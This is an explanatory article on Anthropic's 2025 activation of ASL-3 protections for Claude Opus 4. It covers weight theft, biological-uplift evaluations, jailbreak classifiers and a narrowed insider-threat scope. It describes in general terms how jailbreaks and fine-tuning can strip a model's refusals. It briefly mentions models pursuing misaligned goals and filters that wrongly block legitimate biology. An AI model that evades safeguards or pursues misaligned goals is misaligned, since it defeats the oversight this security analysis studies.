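# Anthropic's 2025 activation of ASL-3 security and the narrowing of its insider-threat scope

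## Background: model weights and the policy that tied security to capability

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models, released Claude Opus 4 under protections it had never applied before, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These protections are meant to keep users from causing catastrophes with the model and to keep thieves from copying it. Anthropic had committed to such measures in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk that requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. Eight days before the release, Anthropic revised the policy so that ASL-3's protections against theft no longer covered insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the model.

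### What a thief would take

A trained language model is stored as a very large collection of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns the text it receives into the text it returns. The developer sets them through training, in which computers repeatedly adjust the numbers using enormous amounts of data. The research organisation RAND (2024) estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Anthropic cites in its policy, that the weights of the leading models took up terabytes of storage.

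Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Someone who has copied the weights needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, and noted that an attacker might infer it from the weights.

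Ordinary users reach Claude through an app or a programming interface, so Anthropic can screen what they ask, block certain answers and watch for abuse. These checks are separate from the model, so a thief who runs the weights on other machines can leave them out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that accompanied Claude Opus 4, gives this as the reason for guarding the weights. Theft would give an attacker persistent access outside the company's monitoring, and the weapons scenarios that worried Anthropic involve long series of exchanges with a model, not single questions.

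Developers build other safeguards into the weights by training models to refuse dangerous requests. A stolen copy would still refuse such requests at first, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them, or train them briefly on chosen examples, which can undo the refusals. Anthropic (2023) judged in the first version of the RSP that this was almost certainly possible for less than 1% of the original training cost.

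The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled the safeguards of models whose weights anyone can download, and points out that nobody can recall weights once they have spread. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that a thief could likewise remove the safeguards from a model with stolen weights and pass the unrestricted model on to others.

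The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Whether a closed model's weights have ever been stolen therefore depends partly on which incidents count. The lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance, since a company may not notice the copying or may keep quiet about it.

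### Two standards for two kinds of failure

Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels used in American laboratories, which require stricter containment for more dangerous pathogens. The company acknowledged in 2023 that the analogy is imperfect, because the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens while the higher AI levels covered systems that nobody had built yet. Anthropic would therefore have to act on some of its rules before it could write the others. The term "ASL" could at first refer to a model as well as to its protections, but since October 2024 it has referred only to the protections.

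Each level has a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard. The Deployment Standard governs use by customers and by Anthropic's own staff, and is meant to stop people from getting help with causing a catastrophe from a model that Anthropic is running. The Security Standard protects the weights and the systems around them from theft and tampering. In 2023 Anthropic distinguished the dangers of using a powerful model from the dangers of merely possessing one. Version 2.2 of the policy still reflected that distinction in one practical respect, because it let the company keep training a model that needed ASL-3 once the Security Standard was in place, whether or not the company had met the Deployment Standard.

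The two standards also differ in whether Anthropic can fix a failure afterward. A jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards, works only until Anthropic discovers and closes it, which the Deployment Standard required the company to do promptly. Anthropic cannot fix a stolen copy of the weights. Theft therefore defeats both standards at once. This is the simplest argument for strong security around a dangerous model, though it does not determine which thieves a company should plan for.

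Every Claude model before Opus 4 ran under ASL-2. ASL-2 security was meant only to produce a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", meaning people who exploit an easy opening. Its measures were typical of a well-run technology company. Anthropic reviewed its suppliers, logged visitors, trained staff in security, encrypted disks, divided its systems so that one breach would not expose everything, and restricted where copies of the weights could be stored. An insider-risk programme matched each employee's access to their job.

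ASL-3 security required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". When Anthropic activated the standard, it described this level as suited to defending against sophisticated non-state attackers. The standard did not cover governments that single out the company for attack. The first version of the RSP had set a slightly higher standard, under which even states should be unable to steal the weights "without significant expense".

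### The thresholds

Since stronger safeguards cost money and slow down work, Anthropic did not apply ASL-3 to every model. It tied the standard to Capability Thresholds, preset levels of ability at which the existing safeguards would no longer be enough. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), two of these thresholds triggered ASL-3.

A model reached the CBRN-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Assessors were to compare what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could have achieved using the online resources of 2023. In both cases, the attackers would have funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. Anthropic conceded that this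 comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was unsure where to set the threshold, so it also kept a confidential list of specific abilities that would meet it.

A model that reached CBRN-3 needed both ASL-3 standards. Anthropic reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass harm, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match.

A model would reach the AI research threshold, called AI R&D-4 in the policy, when it could do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher. The company worried that AI progress could then outrun its ability to assess the risks. Reaching the threshold required ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Instead, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models that pursue misaligned goals (goals other than those their developers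 intended) and explaining how it had reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

The policy also set an early-warning point below this threshold, when a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, or be close to it, by the time a model reached that point. It expected the higher thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, to require ASL-4, which it had not yet worked out in detail but whose security measures would have to withstand theft by states.

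### From test to decision

The procedure began with a quick check on whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model qualified if its performance had improved by as much as it would have with at least four times the training computation, or if six months had passed, during which better fine-tuning and prompting methods would have accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could also order full testing at their discretion.

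Full testing required Anthropic to map the most likely and most serious ways someone could do harm with the model, test whether the model had the necessary skills, show that a realistic attacker could not get more out of it than the testers had, and forecast how much it might improve before the next round. Testers worked on versions without safety training, because Anthropic told them to assume that jailbreaks and theft were possible. A model that refused every dangerous request could therefore still cross a threshold if someone who stole it could unlock the dangerous knowledge.

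Anthropic recorded the results in a Capability Report. To stay at ASL-2, it had to show that the model was sufficiently far below every threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed one. Anthropic foresaw that there might be long periods when it could neither show that a model was near a threshold nor rule out the danger. It was in this position when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.

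To move up to ASL-3, Anthropic had to put the required safeguards in place and make the case in a Safeguards Report that they met the standard. It also tested the model again to make sure that the model did not need ASL-4. If the company could not meet ASL-3 at once, it could use stopgaps that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was ready. The wording of the Security Standard therefore mattered a great deal, because a narrower standard is easier to meet and the consequences of missing it were serious.

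The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a report was good enough. Anthropic named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer in its October 2024 announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. If the two chose to go ahead, they had to share their decision, the report and any feedback on it before release with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The written procedure did not require either body's approval.

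Outside checks were even lighter. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its reports, notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protections, and commission a third-party review about once a year. The review would assess whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether its judgements were right. Staff could report suspected breaches anonymously, but those reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer's conduct could go to the board.

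The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board had to approve them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic had to publish each new version before it took effect and log the changes. Where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, either officer could decide what it meant until the next update. The same two people therefore proposed the rules, interpreted them and decided whether the company had met them. This is fairly common in voluntary schemes, but it means outsiders have to rely on the published wording and the dates when it changed.

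Anthropic had already set out the same procedure in version 2.1, and the revision of May 2025 left it alone. Version 2.2 stayed in force until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced it with a comprehensive rewrite. The main dates up to the release of Claude Opus 4 are these:

- 19 September 2023: the first version of the RSP takes effect and introduces the safety levels.
- 15 October 2024: version 2.0 introduces Capability Thresholds and the two kinds of report, and adds a threshold for AI research.
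- 31 March 2025: version 2.1 adds CBRN-4 and splits the AI research threshold into two levels.
- 14 May 2025: version 2.2 narrows the range of insiders that the ASL-3 Security Standard covers.
- 22 May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 and activates both ASL-3 standards for the first time.

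## Precautionary activation: what Anthropic concluded about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 reports that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the CBRN-3 Capability Threshold, which concerns help with weapons for people with only basic technical training. Anthropic also could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, and said it could not "clearly rule out" the risks that ASL-3 addresses. It called the new protections precautionary and provisional.

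Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 was "precautionary" because its assessment of Claude Opus 4 was unresolved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gave an unresolved result the same consequences as a positive one, so the company had to meet both ASL-3 standards and could not choose the weaker protections.

Such a rule is practical because, as Anthropic observed, determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. A company that waited for proof would leave its model under the weaker protections while the model's status was most in doubt.

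### From choice to obligation

In its announcement, Anthropic made the activation sound more voluntary than it was, writing that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" by giving a model more protection than it is certain to need. But Anthropic also wrote there that it was required to move up a level if it had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold.

Anthropic had judged its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2, but had noticed some improvement on tests related to biological weapons. After releasing that model, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next top model even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they became necessary, and it expected to have to fix and refine them in use.

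That decision was optional when Anthropic made it, because the policy did not require ASL-3 for a model well below the threshold. Once the tests of Opus 4 were inconclusive, Anthropic could no longer have released the model under ASL-2 without breaking its own policy. The date of that finding therefore matters in judging whether Anthropic complied.

Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, told *TIME* that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, 2025). He said the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was close enough that Anthropic could not rule the risk out.

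### The weapons-planning trial

Anthropic uses two kinds of test to determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A rule-out test measures a skill that a dangerous model would need, so a poor result shows that the model is below the threshold. A rule-in test is harder to pass, and a model that passes it has shown the dangerous ability itself. Because rule-in tests usually require trials with human participants and are much harder to run, Anthropic relied mainly on rule-out tests. Any model that had become good at biology was therefore fairly likely to get an inconclusive result, since doing well on a rule-out test leaves the danger possible but unproven.

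The evidence was also almost entirely about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests and drew on analysis by the British and American government AI safety institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks and shared only high-level results with Anthropic. The system card does not include these findings.

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. Other participants could also use a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

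The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided each model group's score by the control group's and called the ratio uplift. It was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift was 1.53, based on an earlier trial that Deloitte regraded with its updated rubric. Every participant made at least one critical error.

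Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift in this trial was 2.53, which was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3.

The spread of the scores supports that caution. The control group's average had a margin of ±13 percentage points. If that margin reflects uncertainty in the average, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.7 to more than 5, even with the Opus 4 score held fixed. A trial with so few people cannot reliably establish whether a model's ratio is above or below 2.8.

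The upper figure, five times the control score, may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that five times the control score of 25% is 125%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores. If 100% was the maximum, a group with perfect plans would have reached a ratio of only 4, so no model could have met the level for significant added risk and the trial could never have confirmed that a model was dangerous. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, called this threshold "absurd" in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025).

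### The other tests of biological ability

The remaining results pointed in different directions. The table compares the two new models with the levels that Anthropic had set.

| Test | Level set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial (uplift) | 2.8 or less acceptable; 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
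| Long virology task 2 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench (general laboratory knowledge) | Human level on all four parts | Three parts | Near human level on three parts |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | Whole task, for at least one pathogen | Not completed | Not completed |

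The long virology tasks gave the strongest sign of danger. They required a model to complete many linked steps correctly using software tools. Opus 4 cleared the rule-in level on one task and came fairly close on the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done substantially worse on both.

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists deliberately try to get dangerous help from a model, produced similar evidence. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning versions of the models with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported that these staff saw substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. Several outside testers also described Opus 4 as qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Yet the Deloitte team found that Opus 4 still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding.

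Some of the other tests were no longer useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, so another high score could not distinguish the new models from one Anthropic had cleared. On the 33 questions about biological weapons, both new models did slightly worse than their predecessors, but Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

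Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI companies' biological tests and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. Written tests don't measure manual laboratory skill, which people largely learn by doing, and provide little information about access to equipment. But the tests did make the danger plausible, and Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. Their judgement fits the rule for unresolved cases, which requires action on weak evidence of danger as long as the evidence for safety is weak too.

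### Ruling out the AI research threshold and ASL-4

The AI research threshold, AI R&D-4, played no part in the activation. Anthropic asked four of its researchers whether Opus 4 could completely automate the work of a junior colleague, and none thought so. The model also scored 0.355 on a set of small research projects, and Anthropic had said in advance that a score below 0.6 would rule the threshold out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored higher, at 0.440. Anthropic suspected that part of the drop came from using instructions and a set-up tuned for the older model, so the score may understate what Opus 4 could do. Still, the survey and the wide gap between 0.355 and 0.6 make it reasonable to conclude that Opus 4 had not reached the threshold.

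Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. For weapons, that meant showing that the model was well below CBRN-4, the threshold for substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources and its own experts. The company relied on three sources of evidence:

- On questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.41, a difference within the margins of error.
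- On four of six computing tasks related to the analysis and design of pathogens, every model tested fell clearly below the level that Anthropic used to rule out concern. On the other two, a substantial share of the answers scored above the lower of two levels set with outside partners.
- One expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days with versions of the model that lacked safeguards, and found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

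Much of this evidence shows only that Opus 4 was little better than its predecessor. That is reassuring if the predecessor was far below CBRN-4, but the tests give limited independent evidence that it was. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which wrote the questions about unusual engineering, expected human experts to score only about 10% on them. Anthropic treated the result as weak evidence and warned that models improving gradually could cross a threshold unnoticed. The conclusion is more convincing than the individual tests, mainly because helping a state's experts is much harder than helping a novice, and Opus 4 had not clearly managed even that.

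### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but kept Sonnet 4 under the older protections because it concluded that the model was below the level of concern. Sonnet 4 had scored only slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the weapons-planning trial, and Deloitte's experts found it similar to that model and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

The published results support this less firmly than Anthropic's wording suggests. Sonnet 4 scored above 0.50 on both long virology tasks, so neither task ruled out the danger. Under Anthropic's scheme for these tasks, the scores fell in a middle zone that called for further evaluation. Anthropic instead pointed out that Sonnet 4 was below the rule-in level, but its policy required evidence that a model was safely below the threshold. The planning trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought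 was probably less capable than the released one. The company planned more analysis but did not expect it to change the decision.

Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic had not explained how it reached its conclusion. The company published results and thresholds but mostly did not say what the thresholds meant or which tests the decision depended on. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

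Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was sceptical that Anthropic could rule out CBRN-3 for Sonnet 4 or for other models weaker than Opus 4, given how poor the evidence was and how far models had already surpassed virology experts on some of the best available tests. He thought the same doubt applied at least as strongly to other companies, and that Anthropic had been more open about its reasoning than they had. If he was right, the rule for unresolved cases required ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 as well.

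Protecting a model that does not need it also has drawbacks. Filters meant to block weapons content also block some legitimate biology, and they use computing power. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which retraining a filter to stop newly discovered jailbreaks raised its rate of false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic argued that the drawbacks of extremely restrictive measures could outweigh their benefits, and that such measures could draw effort away from other work on reducing risk. It also had a commercial reason to avoid them. Kaplan told Perrigo that the company did not want to affect its customers.

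Protecting a model unnecessarily is easier to reverse than failing to protect one that needs it. Anthropic can loosen a filter that blocks too much, but it cannot recover stolen weights or undo an attack. That favours protecting a model when the evidence is unclear. However, Greenblatt's standard would bring so many models under ASL-3 that the threshold would do little to reserve burdensome safeguards for the most dangerous ones. The better, narrower criticism of the Sonnet 4 decision is that the model twice fell within Anthropic's middle range for uncertain results, and the company did not explain in the system card why its other evidence was enough to settle the matter.

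### Whether Anthropic ever settled the question

Anthropic announced that it would continue to evaluate Opus 4 and might return it to ASL-2 or adjust its protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. This was a looser test than the one in its policy, which required ASL-3 for any model that was not sufficiently far below the threshold, including one just short of it.

Anthropic appears never to have published an answer. Its February 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers posed by its models, still had separate sections on safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 models under the heading of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also rewrote its policy that month, making a return to weaker protections less likely for later models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to keeping at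 least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic commented on Opus 4 again in 2026. WDBO, an American news station, reported that the company described its 2025 models as "well below" the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company added that the models' safeguards had mostly aimed to keep novices from getting help. CBRN-3 concerns people with little training, so the comment about sophisticated users does not show whether Opus 4 had crossed that threshold.

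Later research gives a better idea of how much language models help novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers gave novices biology problems solvable at a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, their average score rose from about 5% to 28%, above the 22.1% that experts had averaged.

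Laboratory work has produced less clear results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices with hands-on biology. There was no significant difference between novices with and without the models in how many completed the whole series of tasks. The models may still have helped, but the result is a reason not to treat high scores on written tests as proof that a novice could build a weapon. Anthropic had acknowledged in 2025 that it did not know how far uplift in its tests would carry over to the real world. The later trials make its uncertainty about Opus 4 look reasonable, but they do not resolve it.

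### The safeguards that a thief would leave behind

To meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 against universal jailbreaks, because it expected an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Separate language models, called Constitutional Classifiers, scan users' requests and the model's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. More powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards for jailbreaks that got through. Anthropic also pays researchers between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks, monitors forums and black markets for others, and updates its classifiers when it finds a weakness. Customers who need blocked material for legitimate work can apply for an exemption, which Anthropic grants only after vetting them.

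A thief running the weights elsewhere would escape all these checks, and Anthropic itself once ran models without some of them by mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic ran contractors' conversations without the biological classifiers for eleven months. Webull reported that Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse.

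A small experiment suggests how much an attacker could gain by getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a safeguarded model and a jailbreak developed by an expert. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet search group, while the group with the unsafeguarded model did significantly better than both. Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might work better.

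A thief who removed the model's trained refusals would be in much the same position as the group with the unprotected model. Anthropic considered whether an attack might result from the thief using the stolen model privately or passing an unprotected version on to many others. It thought both less likely than misuse through a publicly known jailbreak. It relied on the ASL-3 Security Standard in judging theft unlikely, so its case for the deployment safeguards depended partly on how well that standard prevented theft of the weights.

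## Which attackers the security standard covered and excluded

The ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against "most attackers". The company's policy attached no figures to either phrase, such as a maximum chance of a successful theft or a number of attempts that the defences had to withstand. It defined the requirement mainly by listing attackers.

In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic listed seven groups as in scope: hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause), criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. A footnote excluded employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the model weights.

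Anthropic excluded two kinds of attacker from the standard. The first was any state-sponsored programme that specifically targets the company, for example by devising a new chain of attacks or compromising an insider. The second was about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks on zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the software's maker.

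These lists do not cover every case. A state attack on thousands of companies at once through a new zero-day would fall into neither list, because it would not be aimed at Anthropic, and the policy covers untargeted state campaigns only when they do not use novel attack chains. The policy does exclude ordinary phishing that a state aims at Anthropic, because it is targeted, even though defences built to stop criminals ought to stop it too.

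A company can also be well protected against each attacker and still face considerable risk overall. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* makes this point about its own estimates, which give the odds for a single operation. If ten groups each make one independent attempt with only a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### Why Anthropic left out capable states

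Anthropic excluded these attackers because further testing, in the follow-up assessment for ASL-4, should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This reasoning fits the weapons thresholds, since a state that employs weapons scientists has little use for a model that can help an undergraduate get part of the way to building a weapon. A model that could substantially help such a state would have reached CBRN-4 and needed stronger security.

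In its 2023 policy, Anthropic expected AI to increase the danger from non-state attackers first. It excluded the same small set of about ten groups from its definition of "non-state attackers" and left measures to avoid strengthening those groups and states for higher safety levels. The later wording is better in one respect because it makes a claim about harm that tests can support or undermine.

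But that claim is only about what the thief would do with the model. A state that stole the weights might share them with an ally or an armed group, or lose them to another hacker. The relevant danger would then be that the model could help novices, which Anthropic had been unable to rule out for Claude Opus 4. States do lose closely guarded secrets. RAND includes several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and cites press reports about the National Security Agency and about CIA hacking tools obtained by WikiLeaks.

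A state would have good reasons to guard a stolen model, since a leak could expose the theft, give rivals the model and arm groups hostile to the state. Theft followed by further spread is therefore less likely than theft alone, but the policy contains no estimate of how much less. Anthropic's case for its deployment safeguards does not provide one either, because it relied on ASL-3 security to make theft unlikely, and that security was not meant to stop these attackers.

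The reason is weaker still for the ten non-state groups. Anthropic identified them by their resources and hacking skill, not their knowledge of biology. A model can fall well short of CBRN-4, which assumes a state's own experts, and still be very useful to well-funded hackers who have no biologists, though such a group might hire experts or get them from a state backer. The policy does not address this difference in expertise.

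Anthropic also set no threshold for cyberattacks. It said the ability to automate sophisticated, destructive cyber operations needed investigation and might require stronger safeguards, and it promised to test for it. The follow-up assessment therefore had no preset limit for a harm that hacking groups and intelligence agencies are especially well placed to cause.

### Where ASL-3 falls on RAND's scale

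RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are a more detailed measure of what ASL-3 required. RAND consulted security and AI experts, listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, and estimated how likely five categories of operation were to succeed with each method. It then defined each security level by the strongest category the defences should usually stop.

| Level | Operations that the defences should usually stop | Rough upper size of such an operation |
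|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, one year, $10 million, plus state resources |
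| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources |

ASL-3 is closest to SL3. RAND's examples of attackers at that level are world-renowned criminal hackers, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, which is nearly Anthropic's list. The lists are similar because Anthropic consulted the people who wrote the report when it drew up its 2023 security measures. SL4 roughly corresponds to the protection against states that Anthropic expected of ASL-4.

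SL3 was a demanding target for the industry. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading AI developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and noted that the companies do not say this publicly.

ASL-3 covers untargeted state campaigns, but this does not raise it to SL4. RAND classifies operations by their resources and capabilities, so a state campaign that devotes few resources to each victim could belong at SL2 or SL3. RAND also estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, so a state could mount an attack on Anthropic that exceeds ASL-3 as part of its routine work.

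The largest mismatch concerns insiders. RAND left them out of SL2 but warned that they were "one of the biggest risks" for a system at that level. At SL3, reducing the risk from insiders is "a key goal". RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of the research team, who might well have access to the weights and would then fall outside Anthropic's standard. ASL-3 aimed for about the same protection as SL3 against outside criminals but fell well short of it against insiders, so describing the two as equivalent gives Anthropic too much credit.

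Splitting the level this way has some justification. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because defending against each takes a similar investment, and it acknowledged that the necessary measures only partly overlap. Its SL3 benchmark combines both sets of measures, so a company can build the defences against outsiders without building all those against insiders. RAND also presented its benchmarks as guidance, not as a compliance regime.

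The experts also disagreed about how far companies should go to reduce the risk from insiders. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people with authorised access, perhaps to the low tens. Others considered this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. They generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and that companies should make significant efforts to reduce it. The dispute was over particular measures, so it gives little support to excluding the insiders with the most access.

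### How the standard applied to three attacks

A criminal group might send Anthropic's staff messages that appear to come from the company's IT department. If an employee entered a password on a fake page, the group could log in, look for ways to widen its permissions, and try to reach a system from which it could copy the model weights.

RAND estimated that the most capable syndicates had a better than 80% chance of getting closer to the weights by tricking staff, and the same chance by widening access they had already gained. Those figures assume an average technology company with only basic security, so they are not forecasts for Anthropic, but they show why a company cannot depend on its staff to spot every fake message.

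Criminal groups were in scope, so Anthropic had to be highly protected against criminals who use a stolen employee account to take the model weights. Its exclusion of certain insiders makes this requirement less clear if the account belongs to an engineer who works with the weights. The footnote refers to risk from an insider, and on a natural reading the thieves are still outsiders. But they can do whatever the engineer can do, and their activity may look much like the engineer's. RAND observed that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them. Anthropic therefore still needed many of those measures, even after it had excluded the engineer as a potential thief.

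A second attacker might be an intelligence agency that scans the internet for companies running software with a known flaw and breaks into as many as it can. Such flaws can stay useful to attackers for years. RAND cites the SamSam ransomware, which from 2015 to 2018 exploited flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. The standard also covered the agency's campaign, and the main defences against it are prompt software updates and barriers that keep a breach in one system from spreading to others.

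If the agency later realises whose network it has entered and assigns specialists to the job, the operation becomes targeted and the standard no longer covers it. Anthropic could not observe that decision. Its best chance to stop the theft would be early, while the intruders were still using ordinary methods that the standard required it to resist.

If the agency had chosen Anthropic from the start, it could have studied the company's systems, found a zero-day in software the company uses, and gotten an agent hired there. Anthropic had excluded both this attack and the agent inside the company. States are more likely than criminals to succeed in placing an agent. RAND put the chance of success at no more than 20% for a crime syndicate, 40% to 60% for a standard state operation, and more than 80% for a state's top-priority operation.

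RAND did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. If Anthropic had promised to stop such an attacker, it would probably have broken the promise or had to keep Opus 4 off the market. This is a more convincing argument for the exclusion than the policy's, but it shows only that the protection was unavailable and leaves open whether the model needed it. Under the standard as written, a state could have stolen the weights of Opus 4 without Anthropic breaking any commitment.

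### From listed measures to a stated outcome

The list of attackers mattered so much because the policy no longer prescribed particular defences. In 2023 Anthropic had stated what ASL-3 security should achieve and had also committed to a series of measures. It would store the weights centrally and have staff use them through managed interfaces instead of downloading them. It would also sweep its premises for intruders, limit the number of queries made with any one set of credentials, and set up decoy systems to detect attackers.

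The 2023 policy called for multi-party controls against insider threats, which require more than one person to approve a sensitive action. If copying the weights needed such approval, a dishonest engineer would have to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague, whatever the engineer's motive and whoever was paying.

Anthropic also promised to publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 measures after RAND's report came out. RAND published it in May 2024, but in October 2024 Stein-Perlman noted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that Anthropic had never published the list.

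Before version 2.2, Anthropic had already replaced the prescribed measures with a requirement to protect against the attackers in scope and a list of things the company had to show. Version 2.2 kept this form. Anthropic had to map the likely threats, build on recognised security frameworks, plan audits, and document how its models would be protected on partners' systems. The text introduces most of the specific controls it mentions with "We expect this will include", and it does not mention multi-party controls by name.

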